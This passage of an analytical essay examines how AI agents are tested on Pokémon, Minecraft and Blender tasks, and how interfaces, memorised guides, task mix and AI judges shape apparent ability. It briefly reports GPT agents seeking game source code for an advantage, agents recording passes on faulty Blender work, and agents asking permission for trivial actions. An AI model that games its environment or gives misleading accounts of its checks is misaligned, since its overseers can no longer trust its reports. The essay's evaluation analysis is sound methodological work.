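The *Crystal* attempts were also short, averaging about 250 turns each. In *FireRed*, the model took 702 turns to reach Pewter City after clearing the trainers in Viridian Forest. It caught a Pikachu in that time, so it wasn't necessarily lost throughout. But if the credit had run out during that stretch, *FireRed* might also have looked like a game the model couldn't navigate.

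There is also some direct evidence about how well models know the two games. Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short questions about each of four Pokémon games, covering facts a player needs to progress. They asked each question separately, without web search, and people marked the answers. *Brown* and *Prism* are fan-made games with new regions and far fewer guides.

| Correct answers about | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
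|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red* (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| *Crystal* (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| *Brown* (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| *Prism* (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

All four models scored about as well on *Crystal* as on *Red*. Opus 5's four-point gap is small enough to be chance. Fable 5 wasn't tested, but it would be surprising if it knew *Crystal* much less well than Anthropic's other recent model. The quiz covers events, items and how places connect, but not where the gaps in a row of ledges are. However, Hu's model already had the correct goal of going west to Cherrygrove City, so knowing more of the plot would hardly have helped it past the ledges. The *Crystal* session is therefore better evidence of poor navigation than of poor memory.

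Karten reports that Gemini finished *Crystal* with more help, using a harness that people kept improving as the model played.

A later run supports part of Hu's account. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes how the model won its first badge in *Sapphire*, set in a third region, after about 1,110 turns. Its notes again described what was coming, including the first gym leader's type of Pokémon and a fight in some woods that it hadn't entered. By then, Hu had changed the harness so that the model could organise its notes as it liked, and the instructions no longer advised short button sequences. The faster progress may therefore have little to do with memory, but the run shows that the *FireRed* result wasn't a fluke.

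Two of Hu's conclusions are well supported: Fable 5 can play the early part of a well-known Pokémon game from screenshots and its own notes, and it knows much of what is coming. The only evidence that it can finish *FireRed* this way is still Anthropic's own run. Anthropic never said that the game was unfamiliar to the model, so the parcel doesn't contradict its announcement. But many people would naturally take the announcement to mean that the model found its way through an unknown world by sight, and the parcel is evidence against that.

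### VideoGameBench

Hu calls the *FireRed* result "a different league" from the best published scores, meaning those on a benchmark from the previous year. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, including *Doom II*, *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*. It kept three of the games secret so that developers couldn't tailor an agent to them. The model receives raw frames and a basic description of the goals and controls. The rules forbid overlays, data from the game's memory and hints from people.

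Zhang and colleagues measured progress using images of important moments, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs. A program compares the game's screen with these images and finds the furthest one the model has reached. If that image appears six minutes into a two-hour walkthrough, the model scores 5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 0.48%. Each reached the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8% of that game, but reached no checkpoints in the other nine games. On *Pokémon Crystal*, GPT-4o scored 0.9% and the other models scored zero.

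Zhang and colleagues also made an easier version that pauses while the model thinks. The top score there was 1.6%, about three times the top score on the original version, because the same *Kirby* checkpoint was averaged over three games instead of ten. GPT-4o did gain from the pauses, since it now reached that checkpoint too.

A lack of guides can't explain these scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that walkthroughs for virtually all video games are online and may have entered the training data. The models failed at much simpler tasks, such as leaving a room, and a model that can't do that gains very little from knowing what comes later in the game. In a Zelda game, all of them saw that the way out of the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character was standing.

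Fable 5's *FireRed* run is good evidence that models have improved a great deal since then. But Hu compares that run with old scores on *Crystal*. Fable 5 got no further than Route 29 in *Crystal*, so a comparison using only that game would show much less improvement.

VideoGameBench's published scores are from models of early 2025, but two newer benchmarks tested more recent ones. *GameBoyWorlds*, by Ashok and colleagues, gave models 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, such as catching a Pokémon by fishing or opening a locked door. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3%. *AtariBench* (2026) gave models ten 30-second runs on each of 20 Atari games. Programs trained for a single game were available for 16 of these, and they beat all the general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14. Neither benchmark tested Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and *GameBoyWorlds* used mostly small,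 cheap models, so the best current models may well do better.

### Maps that a model can't have learned

A tester who wants to know how a model copes with an unfamiliar game has to change the game itself, not just its graphics or words. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of simple games, such as tic-tac-toe with B and W in place of X and O and without the game's name. The models often recognised the original from the rules alone and played about as well as before. Hu's Chinese translation was a similar disguise, and Fable 5 recognised the game immediately.

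Changing the map or the plot is a much better test, because knowledge of the original then becomes useless or misleading. Hu tried this about a month after the *FireRed* run, using a Chinese translation of a fan-made Spanish game in which the player joins the villains, Team Rocket. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that Fable 5 reached only the middle of the first mission in 2,000 turns.

| Game | Turns | Furthest point | Total cost |
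|---|---|---|---|
| *FireRed* | 2,000 | First badge, then Route 3 | $73.50 |
| *Sapphire* | 2,000 | First badge, then the second gym | $93.87 |
| *Crystal* | 763 | Route 29 | Not given |
| *Team Rocket Edition* | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

Hu's description of the run is more informative than the total. At turn 456, the model stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, and walked past it. At turn 1,570, it received a side quest to find someone at the Pokémon Center on that island, but it went back to its starting base. Shortly before the end, it was still guessing where the building was. It handled menus and battles well, and won a rematch against a recruit who had beaten it.

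Hu says the model completed about 1% of the fan-made game, compared with 10% of *FireRed*, but most of that gap is due to the fan-made game being much longer. A person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get as far as the model did in the fan-made game, and two and a half to three hours to get as far as it did in *FireRed*, so the model was about three times slower. Hu also counted 3.4 times as many uses of the word "blocked" in the model's writing, but the model wrote 80% more in this run, so the word was only about 1.9 times as frequent.

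Even the threefold difference may not be entirely due to missing knowledge. The game starts in a warehouse maze that comes late in *FireRed*, and Hu admits that this is far nastier than Pallet Town, where *FireRed* begins. The model also knew something about the warehouse, as it recalled that the original has doors with passwords. Hu calls the harness unchanged, but had by then rewritten the rules for notes and button presses. The new rules are unlikely to explain the slow progress, because the *Sapphire* run used them and went faster than the *FireRed* run.

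Ashok and colleagues ran a similar comparison with *Red* and *Brown*. Their agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash, with software that classified the parts of each screenshot and planned routes, but didn't read the game's memory. On the first frame of *Red*, the agent set itself the goal of triggering a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds it had its first Pokémon, had won a battle and had fetched the parcel. In *Brown*, the player gets a first Pokémon by walking to the next town. The agent wandered in and out of houses, never tried to leave and then got stuck in a loop. Similarly, the agent quickly got its first Pokémon in *Crystal* but never got one in *Prism*.

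This is better evidence than Hu's *Crystal* session, because the quiz results confirm that models have far more knowledge of the official games than of the fan-made ones. *Brown* also has the same style of graphics as *Red*. But *Brown*'s opening may be harder for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge, and the agent also got stuck in *Red*. After bringing the parcel back to the laboratory, it forgot that it already owned a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another.

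The quiz also helps with Hu's question of whether Anthropic trained Fable 5 specially on Pokémon, a game the company has used as a public showcase. Hu suggested giving several companies' models the same test of obscure facts. Ashok and colleagues' quiz is close to that test. OpenAI's model got the highest score on *Red*, and Google's Flash-Lite was not far behind Opus 5. These scores fit ordinary training on public guides better than special training by one company, though they can't rule out some extra training by Anthropic.

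Despite these failures, current models may still be able to learn an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which uses new games designed for the test. ARC Prize lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later version of the model that got stuck in *Brown*, at only 35%, so a stronger model might also have done better in *Brown*. But Ashok and colleagues point out that ARC-AGI-3's environments are fully visible and fairly simple, while a Pokémon player sees only a small part of a large world. Astra also received the boards as text, not as pictures.

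Hu's next planned experiment would be more informative. It uses *FireRed* with the same graphics and engine but a rearranged map, so a model that went north to find Viridian City would be going the wrong way. If the model does worse, the reason might only be that the new map is harder. A tester could check this by having people who have never played Pokémon try both versions. If the newcomers needed 1.2 times as many turns on the new map and the model needed three times as many, the map's difficulty would explain only a small part of the model's slowdown. The rest could come from losing useful knowledge or from following knowledge that is now wrong, and the tester could use the notes to help tell which.

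Such a test needs several runs of each version, at $70 to $110 for every 2,000 turns. It also needs a map that stays private. *Prism* has walkthroughs online, and later models can learn a fan-made game once people write guides to it. Zhang and colleagues kept their three secret games on a private server. A tester could also generate a new map for each round of testing and publish it afterwards so that others can check the results.

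## How the choice of task changes apparent ability

Testers can change how hard a game is by rearranging the map, but they also decide how dangerous the monsters are, how the agent sees and moves, where it starts and what help it can use. Any of these choices can make a manageable game nearly impossible, so the claim that an AI "beat" a game is incomplete without a description of them.

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents the goal of killing a monster called the Ender Dragon in Minecraft, a game about gathering blocks and building with them. The groups tested their agents under very different conditions. Minecraft has no compulsory goal, but many players count killing the dragon as finishing the game. To reach it, a player makes tools, builds a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, and collects ingredients there for Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead the player to an underground stronghold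 and open another portal, which leads to the End, where the dragon lives.

### Google DeepMind's Minecraft run

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model killed the dragon. Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. A program might tell the character to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then read the text that came back, such as the character's position and health or an error message, and wrote the next program. It never saw a picture of the game. A Mineflayer plugin planned the walking routes, but the agents' instructions contained no strategy, so they had to work out what to do and in what order.

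The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, about once every 11 minutes per player. The tokens cost about $520 at the model's introductory price and would cost twice that at the standard price.

People take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, according to HowLongToBeat, a website that collects playing times. The four agents took just over 27 hours, which is 109 player-hours in total and more than twice the human median. The fastest human players can finish a random world in under seven minutes.

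### Finding the stronghold

An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it, but it doesn't show how far away the stronghold is. Nearly 11 hours into the run, an agent called janesick threw two eyes from different places. Its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, which gave the direction of each flight.

If the throws start at P₁ and P₂ and go in directions U₁ and U₂, the stronghold should be where the two lines cross, which is where P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂. This gives one equation for each horizontal coordinate, enough to find the two unknown distances, t₁ and t₂. One throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The program calculated that the lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from that starting point, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from the estimate.

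Experienced players find strongholds the same way, so the model may have learned the method in training. It still had to solve the problem of turning that method into working code at the right moment. The interface made this easier, because the program could look up the eye by name and get its coordinates to several decimal places, while a person has to follow a small object across the sky.

The agents then had to carry the eyes to the stronghold, and the one holding all twelve drowned on the way. That agent and a teammate each sent the eyes' exact location, and the time when the game would delete them, to a third player, who recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

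### Nearly 14 hours in the End

The agents opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes, so the fight with the dragon took slightly more than half the run. The dragon killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they read its internal state from the game and wrote rules about when to approach it. At least a few of the run's 605 deaths were deliberate. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other because emptying the End would unload it and reset the dragon.

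The main problem was that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, an agent pointed this out and found a way to reach the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar. The team took another 4 hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

Gemini had almost certainly learned about the crystals in training, since any guide to the fight mentions them. Yet the team fought for more than seven hours before targeting the crystals. That knowledge and detailed data about the dragon were not enough to produce a good plan.

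In the Gizmodo article *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, Hawking (2026) sees the run as more about handling a large, complicated coding task than killing a dragon. That is a fair description of how the agents played, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. But their longest delay came from poor strategy rather than poor programming, so the run also tested some of what makes the game hard for people.

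### How much the conditions helped

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Mineflayer gave the agents advantages. It gave them exact information about which blocks and creatures were nearby, including blocks behind solid rock. Many public Minecraft servers ban players who use software to see through rock. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

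The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player. Dead players also came back to life, and they or a teammate could often recover their belongings, so 605 deaths slowed the team without ending the run. The same agents would have lost early on in a version of the game where death is permanent.

The team was fairly lucky with its random world. The agents found 55 blocks of lava in a village, a convenient source of the obsidian needed for a Nether portal, and lit their portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes. A less convenient start might have delayed them by hours.

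The agents also had a web-search tool, but none of their game programs made a network request, and no web source appears in their chat or in the report of a fifth agent, which watched the game without playing. This is decent but indirect evidence that they didn't look up a guide. They probably had little need for one, since Gemini already has extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer. *MineExplorer* (2026) criticises Minecraft benchmarks in general for depending on game-specific knowledge, which makes their results harder to apply to the real world.

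Faldor and colleagues report that this was the first launch they tried, so they didn't select it after a series of failures. But a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and they acknowledge that one success can't show how reliable the setup is.

### The same dragon under other conditions

Two community projects had reported killing the dragon before the Gemini paper came out. In AI Bengineering, a Claude Opus 5 agent working alone did it in September 2026 on Normal difficulty. It faced stronger monsters than the Gemini team did, but it had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, so it didn't have to write its own. A project by R. Malde combined a planner with a model that selected actions. It used a fixed map chosen for speedruns. It also ran on Peaceful difficulty, which removes nearly all of the hostile monsters that caused most of the Gemini team's deaths.

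Faldor and colleagues call their run the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents, to their knowledge. Given the two earlier runs, this claim depends on the agents having had only the standard Mineflayer library, with no human-written game tools and no map scouted beforehand. Those differences are substantial, but they don't show that Gemini is a better player than Claude, which had harder opponents and no teammates.

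A fixed map can be a large advantage to an agent that is told what the map contains. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find and mine an ore in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents that received only memories from before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with none, so the benefit came from knowing where to dig.

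Su and colleagues also set agents the dragon task with an interface closer to a human player's. The agents received pictures of the game and text with details such as their position, health and inventory, and acted through keyboard and camera commands. None of the 48 runs killed the dragon. GPT-6 Astra did best, reaching 16 of 24 milestones with a new memory system and an average of 6.3 without persistent memory.

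| Run | Agent and interface | Difficulty and world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faldor and colleagues | Four Gemini agents writing Mineflayer programs | Easy, random world | Killed the dragon |
| AI Bengineering | One Claude agent with 37 ready-made tools | Normal | Killed the dragon |
| Malde | A planner and an action-selection model | Peaceful, fixed speedrun map | Killed the dragon |
| Su and colleagues | Single agents using pictures, some text, and keyboard and camera commands | Three worlds, limit of 36,000 steps | None of 48 runs killed it |

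Working from pictures of the screen clearly made Minecraft harder. One agent wrote a program to tell a blaze, a monster in the Nether, from ordinary fire by checking whether the pixels were yellow or orange. Mineflayer would have given it the monster's name and position. But the table doesn't establish that current models can't finish the game when they have to look at the screen.

But the step limit may matter as much as the pictures. In Su and colleagues' published logs, a step is one tick of the game's clock, and Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks per second. The limit of 36,000 steps allowed only about 30 minutes of game time. Runs took up to 14 hours in real time, presumably because the game paused while the model computed its next action. The Gemini team had more than 27 hours. Most people would also fail to kill the dragon in half an hour.

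Within its 30 minutes, Astra got as far as collecting netherrack, the common rock of the Nether. The Gemini team took 1 hour and 42 minutes to light its portal, although its clock kept running while the agents were thinking. Astra also worked alone, and each death reset its belongings and any changes it had made to the world. So its failure to finish is weak evidence about what it could do from pictures with more time. More time might not have helped the agents with simpler memory or none, since Su and colleagues report that they stopped progressing after at most 13 milestones.

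No outside group appears to have repeated the Gemini run itself. Mineflayer is free and Gemini 4 Argon is available to buy, and ten runs would cost about $5,200 at the introductory price. An outsider would also need Google DeepMind's coding agent or a good substitute.

### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

A benchmark with many tasks has a similar problem, because its overall score depends on how many tasks of each kind it contains. Suppose two models are tested on building objects and characters in Blender. Model A succeeds on 90% of the objects and 40% of the characters, while model B succeeds on 75% of the objects and 60% of the characters. If w is the share of tasks that are objects, a model's overall score is w times its object score plus (1 − w) times its character score.

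| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 90% | 75% |
| Characters | 40% | 60% |
| Overall, if 80% of tasks are objects | 80% | 72% |
| Overall, if 20% of tasks are objects | 50% | 63% |

Model A leads by 8 points on one benchmark and trails by 13 on the other, although neither model has changed. A leads when objects make up more than 4/7 of the tasks (about 57%), so someone who wants A to win only has to include enough objects, and can still report every result honestly.

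Blender benchmarks mix categories of task, and their makers often have no strong reason for the exact proportions. If VibePrevisBench counts its 242 tasks equally, its 86 reference-video tasks determine more than a third of the score. That weighting may suit a film studio but be wrong for someone who makes furniture models. Publishing a score for each category would let users apply their own weights.

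Where a task ends can also affect a comparison. Su and colleagues tested Astra with four kinds of memory on two Minecraft tasks. The shorter ends when the agent mines a diamond, and the longer continues to the dragon. PRO-LONG and VISTA are versions of harnesses that other researchers had used on ARC-AGI-3.

| Memory available to Astra | Diamond task (out of 10 milestones) | Dragon task (out of 24 milestones) |
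|---|---|---|
| No persistent memory | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| VISTA | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Su and colleagues' system | 10.0 | 16.0 |

The top three systems look nearly equal on the diamond task, where there is little room left for improvement, but the dragon task separates them much more clearly. Each average comes from only three runs. The best agent's score also depends on what the tester counts. A headline could accurately report that it completed 100% of the diamond milestones, that it completed 67% of the dragon milestones, or that it killed the dragon in none of its runs.

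### Tasks that flatter and tasks that embarrass

Developers have an obvious reason to publicise tasks their models do well. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI highlights scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, alongside the model's ARC-AGI-3 result. The tests are difficult and the scores are impressive, but near-perfect results give little information about where the model fails.

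Google DeepMind's choice also favoured its model, since it gave a coding agent a game it could play by writing code. This is reasonable given that Faldor and colleagues describe their purpose as studying the coordination and persistence that long software projects need. Someone who wanted to know how well Gemini plays video games would have chosen another interface.

When a model does well at a task that suits it, enthusiastic reporters can rank it above models that nobody tested on that task. CozyBlaze, who had Astra play *Portal*, avoids calling the run a benchmark, according to Notebookcheck. The article still puts Astra in a league of its own, after noting that rival companies have focused on other kinds of work. A lack of published *Portal* runs by other models isn't evidence that they would fail. The article also describes the game as an unfamiliar environment, though *Portal* came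 out in 2007 and guides to it are easy to find.

Sceptics have the opposite incentive, and strange failures are easy to find in long games. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* is about a 141-hour Minecraft test in which a monster called a Creeper blew Astra up. The full headline adds that Astra got further than any other AI system in the test, which is also informative but less memorable than the potatoes. Readers who compare this headline with the Gemini result might also conclude that Gemini is far better at Minecraft, but showing that would require testing both models under the same conditions.

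The start-up investor Y Combinator gave agents a much vaguer goal in the same game. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) describes how 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol created jobs such as "sole fertilizer operator", asked permission for trivial actions and failed to set up a sustainable food supply. After dying a few times, they preferred to huddle in shelters, even though death wasn't permanent.

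These are real failures of coordination, but the experiment lasted only three hours. Three hours into its own run, the Gemini team hadn't yet brought back any blaze powder, an ingredient for the Eyes of Ender, from the Nether. It is also harder to judge whether agents are "thriving" than whether they have killed a dragon. In two other games, *Bed Wars* and *Mindustry*, the experimenters found that GPT agents were aggressive and well coordinated, and that they looked for source code to gain an advantage. Someone who saw only the Minecraft experiment would probably call the model timid, even though its behaviour in the other two games might seem ruthless.

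Test makers can limit both kinds of bias by fixing the tasks beforehand and counting every run, which they need to do anyway to calculate a success rate. It also helps if they explain who the test is for and why they included each task. A games studio might reasonably care more about *Portal* than a bank would, but both can judge the test better with that explanation.

### Failing for the wrong reason

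A model can fail an unusual task for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose a tester gives a model a picture of a maze to measure its planning. If the model mistakes a wall for an opening, it may plan a route that would work if the opening were there. The tester would then attribute the failure to poor planning, when the model had misread the picture.

Su and colleagues asked agents to build a Nether portal. Each agent started on a clear platform with the right tools and more than enough obsidian, and the prompt specified exactly where to put the ten blocks needed. The agents still had to place them correctly from a first-person view, and only one of three memory systems led to a working portal within 6,000 steps. This result is informative about spatial skill, but the task would be a poor test of planning because the prompt supplied the plan. With Mineflayer, an agent can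 instead specify the coordinates of each block, and the Gemini team found the materials and built its own portal in under two hours.

A tester can check for this problem by giving the model the same puzzle in text, as ARC-AGI-3's harness does. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. If Astra had received pictures and misread the boards, its rules would have been wrong and the tester might never have seen this ability. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to know only basic concepts, so a model shouldn't fail merely because it has never heard of Eyes of Ender.

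A text version is an imperfect check because exact coordinates also make it easier to calculate a route. The tester can instead keep the picture and ask the model to list what the picture shows before planning. If the list is wrong but the plan would have worked for the scene as listed, the model failed because it misread the picture.

Whether that fault matters depends on the job. A delivery company may only need an agent that plans well from text to schedule its vans. An artist who wants an agent to arrange furniture in Blender needs one that can detect from the image when a chair is halfway through a wall.

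## Judging Blender scenes and games that an AI has made

Blender is a free, open-source program for making 3D models, scenes and animations. People usually use a mouse to shape objects, choose their materials, and place lights and a camera. Blender then calculates the picture the camera would take, called a render. Scripts in the programming language Python can control most of the same functions, and most AI agents use Blender this way.

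To make a table, an agent might write a few lines of Python that create a flat box for the top and four thin boxes for the legs. It runs the script and gets back the result or an error message. It can then query the scene for the position and size of each object, or render a picture and look at it. If a leg sticks through the table top, the agent corrects the coordinates and runs the script again. The agents that Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BlenderWorld* also had tools for finding and importing ready-made models, so an AI may not have built an impressive object in its scene.

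A scene is harder to mark than a game with a clear ending. A tester can check whether the Ender Dragon is dead, but a request for a cosy living room has many good answers. Even a request to copy a photograph leaves a lot open, because the photograph doesn't show details such as the back of the sofa. A tester who compared every living room with a single reference room would mark down others that were just as good.

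One solution is to write down the requirements that any good answer must meet, as BlenderWorld does. Another is to have agents copy objects for which the tester already has a 3D original. The second method gives more exact scores but covers much less of what people want from Blender.

### How BlenderWorld marks a scene

BlenderWorld, published in October 2026, has 223 tasks based on practical jobs such as renovation proposals, product pictures, storyboards and classroom models. Of these, 145 include pictures or videos, and 59 include a separate file of details such as dimensions, materials or camera settings. The agent has to deliver an editable Blender file and any requested pictures or animations, and it scores zero if the Blender file is missing.

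Each task has a *rubric*, which is a list of separate yes-or-no requirements for marking a piece of work. The rubrics contain 2,651 requirements, about 12 per task. Each requirement has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, and 83% have a weight of 3. Some requirements combine several conditions, and a scene passes these only if it meets every condition.

Once the agent has finished, a second agent opens the finished file and renders the scene from eight viewpoints chosen to show what the task requires. It can move the camera but must not repair the scene. An AI judge uses these renders and the delivered pictures to decide whether the scene meets 42% of the requirements. The other 58% concern things that pictures can't reliably show, such as exact dimensions, so an agent checks them by inspecting the file.

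The judge also rates the scene from 1 to 10 on eight qualities, including realism, physical plausibility and completeness. If yⱼ is 1 when the scene meets requirement j and 0 when it doesn't, wⱼ is the weight of that requirement, and d₁ to d₈ are the quality ratings, the scores are:

- Requirement score = 100 × Σwⱼyⱼ / Σwⱼ
- Quality score = 100 × (d₁ + … + d₈) / 80
- Task score = (requirement score + quality score) / 2

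A scene that meets 11 of 12 equally weighted requirements and has an average rating of 7 would score (91.7 + 70) / 2, or about 81.

### A score of 79.9 with most tasks incomplete

Fang and colleagues tested 13 models, each at its highest available reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra came first on every measure of the finished work, but it met all the requirements on only 42.2% of tasks.

| Model | Overall score | Requirement score | Quality score | Tasks with every requirement met |
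|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.9 | 87.3 | 72.6 | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 65.1 | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 74.7 | 60.7 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.7 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 10.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 31.8 | 28.9 | 34.7 | 0.45% |

The two figures for Astra are compatible because the overall score gives partial credit and the completion rate doesn't. If Astra had an independent 87.3% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all 12 in a typical task only about 20% of the time (0.873^12). It did so about twice as often because its misses were concentrated in certain tasks.

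Astra met every requirement on 94 tasks and missed only one on another 64, so it missed at most one on 71% of the tasks, compared with 48% for Opus 5. Some of the scenes that missed one requirement could still have serious faults, because a requirement can cover several conditions, and even a sofa with no back counts as only one missed requirement.

The overall score is more useful to an artist who will finish the scene by hand, while the 42.2% figure is more useful to a company that won't check the scene. Even the 42.2% figure doesn't guarantee that a scene looks good, because it doesn't include the quality ratings. Every model got its lowest quality rating for realism, with Astra averaging 6.6 out of 10.

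Astra did best on procedural and game assets (86.8) and on products and manufacturing (83.9). Its weakest category was rendering and simulation, the only one of the nine it didn't lead, where it scored 71.1 and Opus 5 scored 74.5. One task it failed called for balls to roll together and leave trails of paint. Astra included the objects, but the canvas stayed blank.

In art and animation, Astra met most of the requirements (89.6) but had its lowest quality score (64). In one scene, it produced paws that looked unnaturally like fingers. It is harder to write a yes-or-no requirement that catches this flaw than one that checks whether a lion cub has four paws. The smallest category has only nine tasks, so small differences between categories may be due to chance. The order of the top four models stays the same when every category counts equally.

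### Faults that one picture can hide

Fang and colleagues traced three failures to the steps that caused them. In each case, the agent's output passed a narrow check.

The first task asked for a scene with two people inspecting a soybean field. Astra cut the people out of the reference photograph, put each cutout on a flat surface facing the camera, and added separate objects to cast their shadows. The cutouts looked convincing from the front but vanished from the side. Better textures wouldn't have fixed this, because the scene had no 3D people.

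GPT-5.6 Sol had to create a trick photograph in which a person lies on the grass with raised legs and their shoes seem to touch a distant tower. It calculated where the shoes and tower would appear in the picture, and required the alignment error to be less than one millionth. The alignment passed, but Sol hadn't checked whether the ground supported the person, and there was a visible gap between the body and the lawn.

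Opus 5 failed because it misread a request for a sofa with wooden legs 150 mm long, plus brass casters. In its task list, it wrote that the legs should be 150 mm including the casters, so it made 102 mm of wood and 48 mm of caster. It then measured the distance from the floor to the frame, got 150.0 mm and recorded a pass. The evaluator measured the wood alone and found it 32% too short.

Sol and Opus 5 both measured accurately, but neither measurement could have revealed the fault. An agent's report that it has checked its work is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows what the agent checked.

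The camera angle in a showcase image, such as those from Astra's launch, can hide faults like these. The faults matter to someone who wants to walk through the scene or use its objects in a game, but hardly to a customer who only wants a still picture. A side view would expose the flat people, and a low close-up would expose the floating body. But few viewers would notice from any angle that the sofa's legs had 48 mm too little wood. A developer who wants to prove that its model made a sound 3D scene should publish the Blender file, so that others can move the camera and measure the objects.

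BlenderWorld's rules leave some room for these shortcuts. When the pictures the agent delivered conflict with the evaluator's eight renders, the judge gives priority to the agent's pictures. Fang and colleagues chose this rule so that scores would reflect the work as delivered, but it could allow an object that looks right only from the agent's camera to pass a requirement about its appearance. The evaluation did, however, identify the people in the soybean field as flat cards.

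Looking at more renders doesn't necessarily prevent such faults, because an agent can miss a fault or notice it and fail to fix it. Astra looked at an average of 15 images per task, compared with 27 for Opus 5 and 31 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These averages don't show how much each model gained from looking, because the models differ in many other ways.

### How far to trust the AI judge

The scores depend on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that chose the viewpoints, set the requirements and rated the quality. To test it, Fang and colleagues showed three people 150 pairs of results, with both results in a pair made from the same request, and asked them to pick the one they preferred or call a tie. Leaving out three pairs on which the reviewers split three ways, the model's overall scores agreed with the majority on 83% of the remaining 147.

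The judge agreed with people on only 69% of the 70 pairs whose average scores were less than ten points apart, compared with 96% (74) of the other 77 pairs. It can reliably tell a good scene from a bad one but is much less reliable when two scenes are similar in quality. People presumably also disagree more with each other about close pairs, so some of the judge's disagreements with them may reflect taste rather than mistakes.

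Astra leads Opus 5 by only 6.9 points, but this is an average over 223 tasks, so the judge's random mistakes would mostly cancel out and are unlikely to have decided the ranking. A consistent bias, such as a preference for one developer's visual style, could still distort the result because it wouldn't average out.

The test with human reviewers is weaker evidence for the 42.2%, because the reviewers compared whole scenes and didn't check the judge's decisions on individual requirements. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of met requirements, it would deny a perfect result to more than a fifth of flawless scenes with 12 requirements. Wrongly passing requirements would give some flawed scenes a perfect result. The true completion rate could therefore be noticeably higher or lower, even if the judge is usually right about which of two scenes is better.

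The requirement score alone matched people's choices on 73% of pairs, and the quality score alone on 80%. The requirements are still useful, because a person comparing two sofas will probably choose the better-looking one without measuring its legs, but a furniture maker needs to know their length.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the results can't show how consistently it would complete any particular task. They are still strong evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5 on this set. Astra alone met every requirement on 54 tasks and Opus 5 alone did so on 17, a split that would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. The 0.9-point gap between Qwen3.8-Max in fifth place and GLM-5.3-Flash in sixth is far too small to support a similar conclusion.

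The models also ran in different harnesses, with the two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and the other eleven in Anthropic's Claude Code. This is reasonable for comparing Astra with Opus 5, since each ran in its own developer's software. It may be unfair to models from Google, Moonshot and others, which ran in a competitor's harness.

OpenAI's models competed and also had a large role in the marking. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and edited the rubrics, and pilot runs of its own work helped identify unclear requirements. Models from Google and Anthropic then reviewed the drafts, with some human review, which should have caught the more obvious biases. Opus 5 also beat Sol by more than five points, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put both GPT models on top. But Fang and colleagues report the full ranking with only the OpenAI judge. Marking all the scenes again with judges from two other companies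 would be a better test.

Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Max came fifth and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B came tenth, so there is no obvious sign that they designed the benchmark to make their own models win. But the benchmark could still give Qwen models a smaller advantage, and outsiders would need to rerun the evaluation to check.

### Copying objects with a known shape

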